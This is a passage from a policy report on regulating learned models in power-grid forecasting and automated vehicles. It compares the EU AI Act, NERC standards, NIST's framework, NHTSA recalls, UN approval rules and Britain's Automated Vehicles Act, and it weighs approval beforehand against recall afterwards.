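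These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The new date is fixed, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so companies may have to comply before the other standards are ready.

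A system already in use on that date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility could therefore install a model in November 2027 and run it for years without being subject to the duties. Retraining the model every winter would change its parameters but arguably not its design, so the exemption could continue.

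The net-load forecaster may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a supervised forecast of grid imbalances because the link to harm is not direct, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, adds that a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

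The exclusion is harder to defend for a forecaster that helps set the reserve, as MISO's does, because the safety function then depends on the forecast. Under the Omnibus, which came after the draft, a system counts as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. A forecast that could leave a hospital without power might meet that test. But a model that underestimates the effect of wildfire smoke is working as its developers built it, so a lawyer could argue that it has neither failed nor malfunctioned. The final guidelines would need to settle whether such an insufficiency counts as a failure or malfunction.

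The draft is even harder to apply to anomaly detection. In one example, a tool that looks for unusual grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown is high-risk, but in another, a tool that flags unusual grid data for an operator to check is not. A provider could plausibly describe the same software either way.

### NERC standards and state commissions

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can enforce them with penalties. They mostly prescribe results and procedures, regardless of which tools the operator uses. BAL-002, for example, requires operators to restore the balance between supply and demand within 15 minutes of a sudden large loss of generation. For extreme cold, TOP-002-5 requires operators to have a method for setting an adequate reserve margin and producing a five-day hourly forecast.

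Neither standard sets a maximum forecast error or requires tests of a learned model on unusual days. An auditor can confirm that the operator has a forecasting method and follows it without learning much about whether the model works at −20 °C. The cybersecurity standards may also not cover a model that runs on its supplier's servers.

Mondaq (2026), a legal analysis for power generators, leaves open whether a violation caused by AI brings the same exposure as one caused by a person. The standards apply to the company, so counting on leniency would be risky. But when setting a penalty, NERC considers the company's compliance programme, its past record and whether it reported the violation itself. A written assessment from before the event could therefore help an operator show that it had taken care.

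State utility commissions decide what utilities may charge and can refuse to let them recover the cost of an imprudent decision. As of August 2026, none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. On 24 March, the Arizona Corporation Commission announced an inquiry in *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry covers how electricity, gas and larger water companies use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment procurement, according to EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026). The commission planned a workshop for later in the year. New York has chosen to audit its utilities' AI use. Auditors can compare a utility's answers with its records, but neither the inquiry nor the audit by itself sets requirements for a model.

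State rules would also leave a gap because FERC regulates MISO and PJM. A state commission could set strict tests for its utilities' models and still have no authority over the regional forecast that determines how much reserve those utilities share.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the system's context and possible harms), measure (testing) and manage (the response to the risks found). Governing continues throughout, and an organisation repeats the other three as the system changes.

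For the forecaster's owner, the work could look like this:

| Function | What the owner does | What engineering methods have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Names who may switch the forecaster off, sets a limit on risk, and agrees on notice of updates with the supplier | A limit in usable terms, such as one evening of too little reserve in ten years |
| Map | Records that the forecast sets the reserve, and lists everyone else who uses it | A hazard analysis that finds the smoky evening when two errors cancel out on the screen |
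| Measure | Tests the forecast on the coldest evenings and reports the uncertainty | The calculation that ten good days still allow a failure rate of 26% |
| Manage | Chooses a treatment, prepares a fallback and monitors both | The size of the minimum reserve and the latest time to order spare plants |

The framework is most useful for questions that engineers tend to leave to someone else, such as who has the authority to take the model out of use on a Sunday afternoon. But it sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify the answers. An owner could complete all four functions and still keep a forecaster that fails on every cold evening, if the owner had set a loose enough limit.

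A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector. Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose one for critical infrastructure in *Concept Note*, which would cover industrial control systems. Its example uses include optimisation software that "degrade[s] gracefully" in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The forecaster's fallback has to do something similar. However, the concept note is only a plan for the profile, and the original framework is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Operators can already use the framework's four functions, but they should expect to revise their paperwork.

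### NHTSA's reports and recalls

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but none of these standards specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits. NHTSA's main powers apply once the cars are on the road.

Under a standing order from 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes of driverless systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. That threshold should exclude many of the trivial contacts that Teoh and colleagues had to sort out by hand.

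The order does not cover a car whose only automation is emergency braking, so NHTSA would learn of crashes involving the example car with the object detector mainly through complaints and the general reports that all manufacturers file. Crash reports also miss hazards that have not yet caused a crash. Waymo says its school-bus defect was one such hazard.

NHTSA's recall power suits learned components better than its crash reports do. US law counts a flaw in a vehicle's performance as a defect, so NHTSA can seek a recall over an insufficiency. A manufacturer must file a report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. This deadline is weak because it runs from the company's decision. In the school-bus case, Waymo filed the recall 79 days after the first event it later linked to the defect.

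NHTSA is also updating its guidance for companies, which would remain voluntary. It opened a year-long public comment period on 31 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The proposed chapters cover topics including safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and dealing with emergency crews.

### UN approval rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules are set out in two regulations under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and countries must write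 this regulation into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it takes effect in late January 2027. The European Commission (2025) explains that the EU can then use it in its approval system, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU legislation. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

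GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and roads, submit a safety case, and monitor their vehicles in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. This gives developers no fixed threshold to train for, but it makes the result depend on the examiner. An authority with few specialists might not ask how many different dummies the track team used, and other countries could still have to accept its approval.

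Regulators are already working on the gaps. In October 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that match no requirement. They also raised the possibility of rules for cars whose remote help does not arrive, as happened in San Francisco. Japan asked how to treat end-to-end systems, since investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. GlobalAutoRegs summarises all three papers.

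An older and more specific check applies to the object detector. UN Regulation No. 152 requires track tests of automatic emergency braking, including one with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. The car passes if it meets the speed limits for the test. A pass is good evidence that the car will brake for that dummy in those conditions, but little evidence that it will brake for a person crouching by a van.

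Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval with later supervision. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Authorities can demand information, impose fines and suspend an authorisation, and special inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. As of June 2025, the government planned to apply the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

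The EU AI Act adds little to these vehicle rules directly. Vehicle type approval falls under Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply. The Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B products. The Commission's draft examples class a learned system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, with duties from December 2027, yet the Act imposes no direct duties for the detector in a car approaching those lights.

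### Approval beforehand or recall afterwards

Supporters of approval argue that the public should not have to discover a manufacturer's mistakes. Before Waymo carried any passengers, an examiner could have asked how its cars respond to a flooded road or a closed lane. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data. Under a recall system, the regulator has to notice a problem and then request the evidence.

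But approval of the original vehicle would not have caught the school-bus fault, which came from an update to cars already in service. Requiring approval of every update would delay urgent fixes as well as harmful changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands has proposed that regulators instead approve how a company collects data, tests models and controls changes. The company could then update a model more quickly, without a new approval, but regulators would again depend on the company's own tests to catch a bad update.

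Those who favour recalls reply that real roads reveal conditions no examiner would think of, and that waiting can also cause injuries. Suppose a million cars could receive the object detector, each drives 15,000 km a year, and the detector prevents 3 serious injuries per billion kilometres:

injuries from a six-month delay = 7.5 billion km × 3 per billion km ≈ 22

Without approval, a detector might go into use with a flaw that causes one serious injury per 100 million km. If the maker takes 56 days to find and fix it, as Waymo did in the school-bus case, the cars cover 2.3 billion km and the flaw injures about 23 people. Approval would be worth the delay only if the flaw was almost certain to exist and the examiner was almost certain to find it. If one new detector in ten has such a flaw and examiners find half of these flaws, approval prevents about one injury, but the delay leads to 22.

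The calculation favours recalls only because it treats the detector's benefit as known. An examiner would still need to find out whether a new driverless taxi prevents any injuries, so waiting might lead to no additional ones. In this example, a one-week review would also lead to less than one additional injury, and a flaw that stayed hidden for two years would injure far more than 23 people. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast examiners can work and how quickly companies notice their own mistakes.

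Reporting near misses could speed up the second part. European Commission researchers tested simple warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). The recordings show human drivers, so regulators would have to check that the measure also works for automated cars, which may fail in different ways.

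The forecaster's errors are visible the next day, so a regulator could leave ordinary accuracy to monthly reports, which cost little and would show a gradual decline. But extreme cold may come only once a year, and customers may already have lost power by the time a report shows a failure. The regulator could therefore review the forecaster's safety case for extremely cold evenings before each winter.
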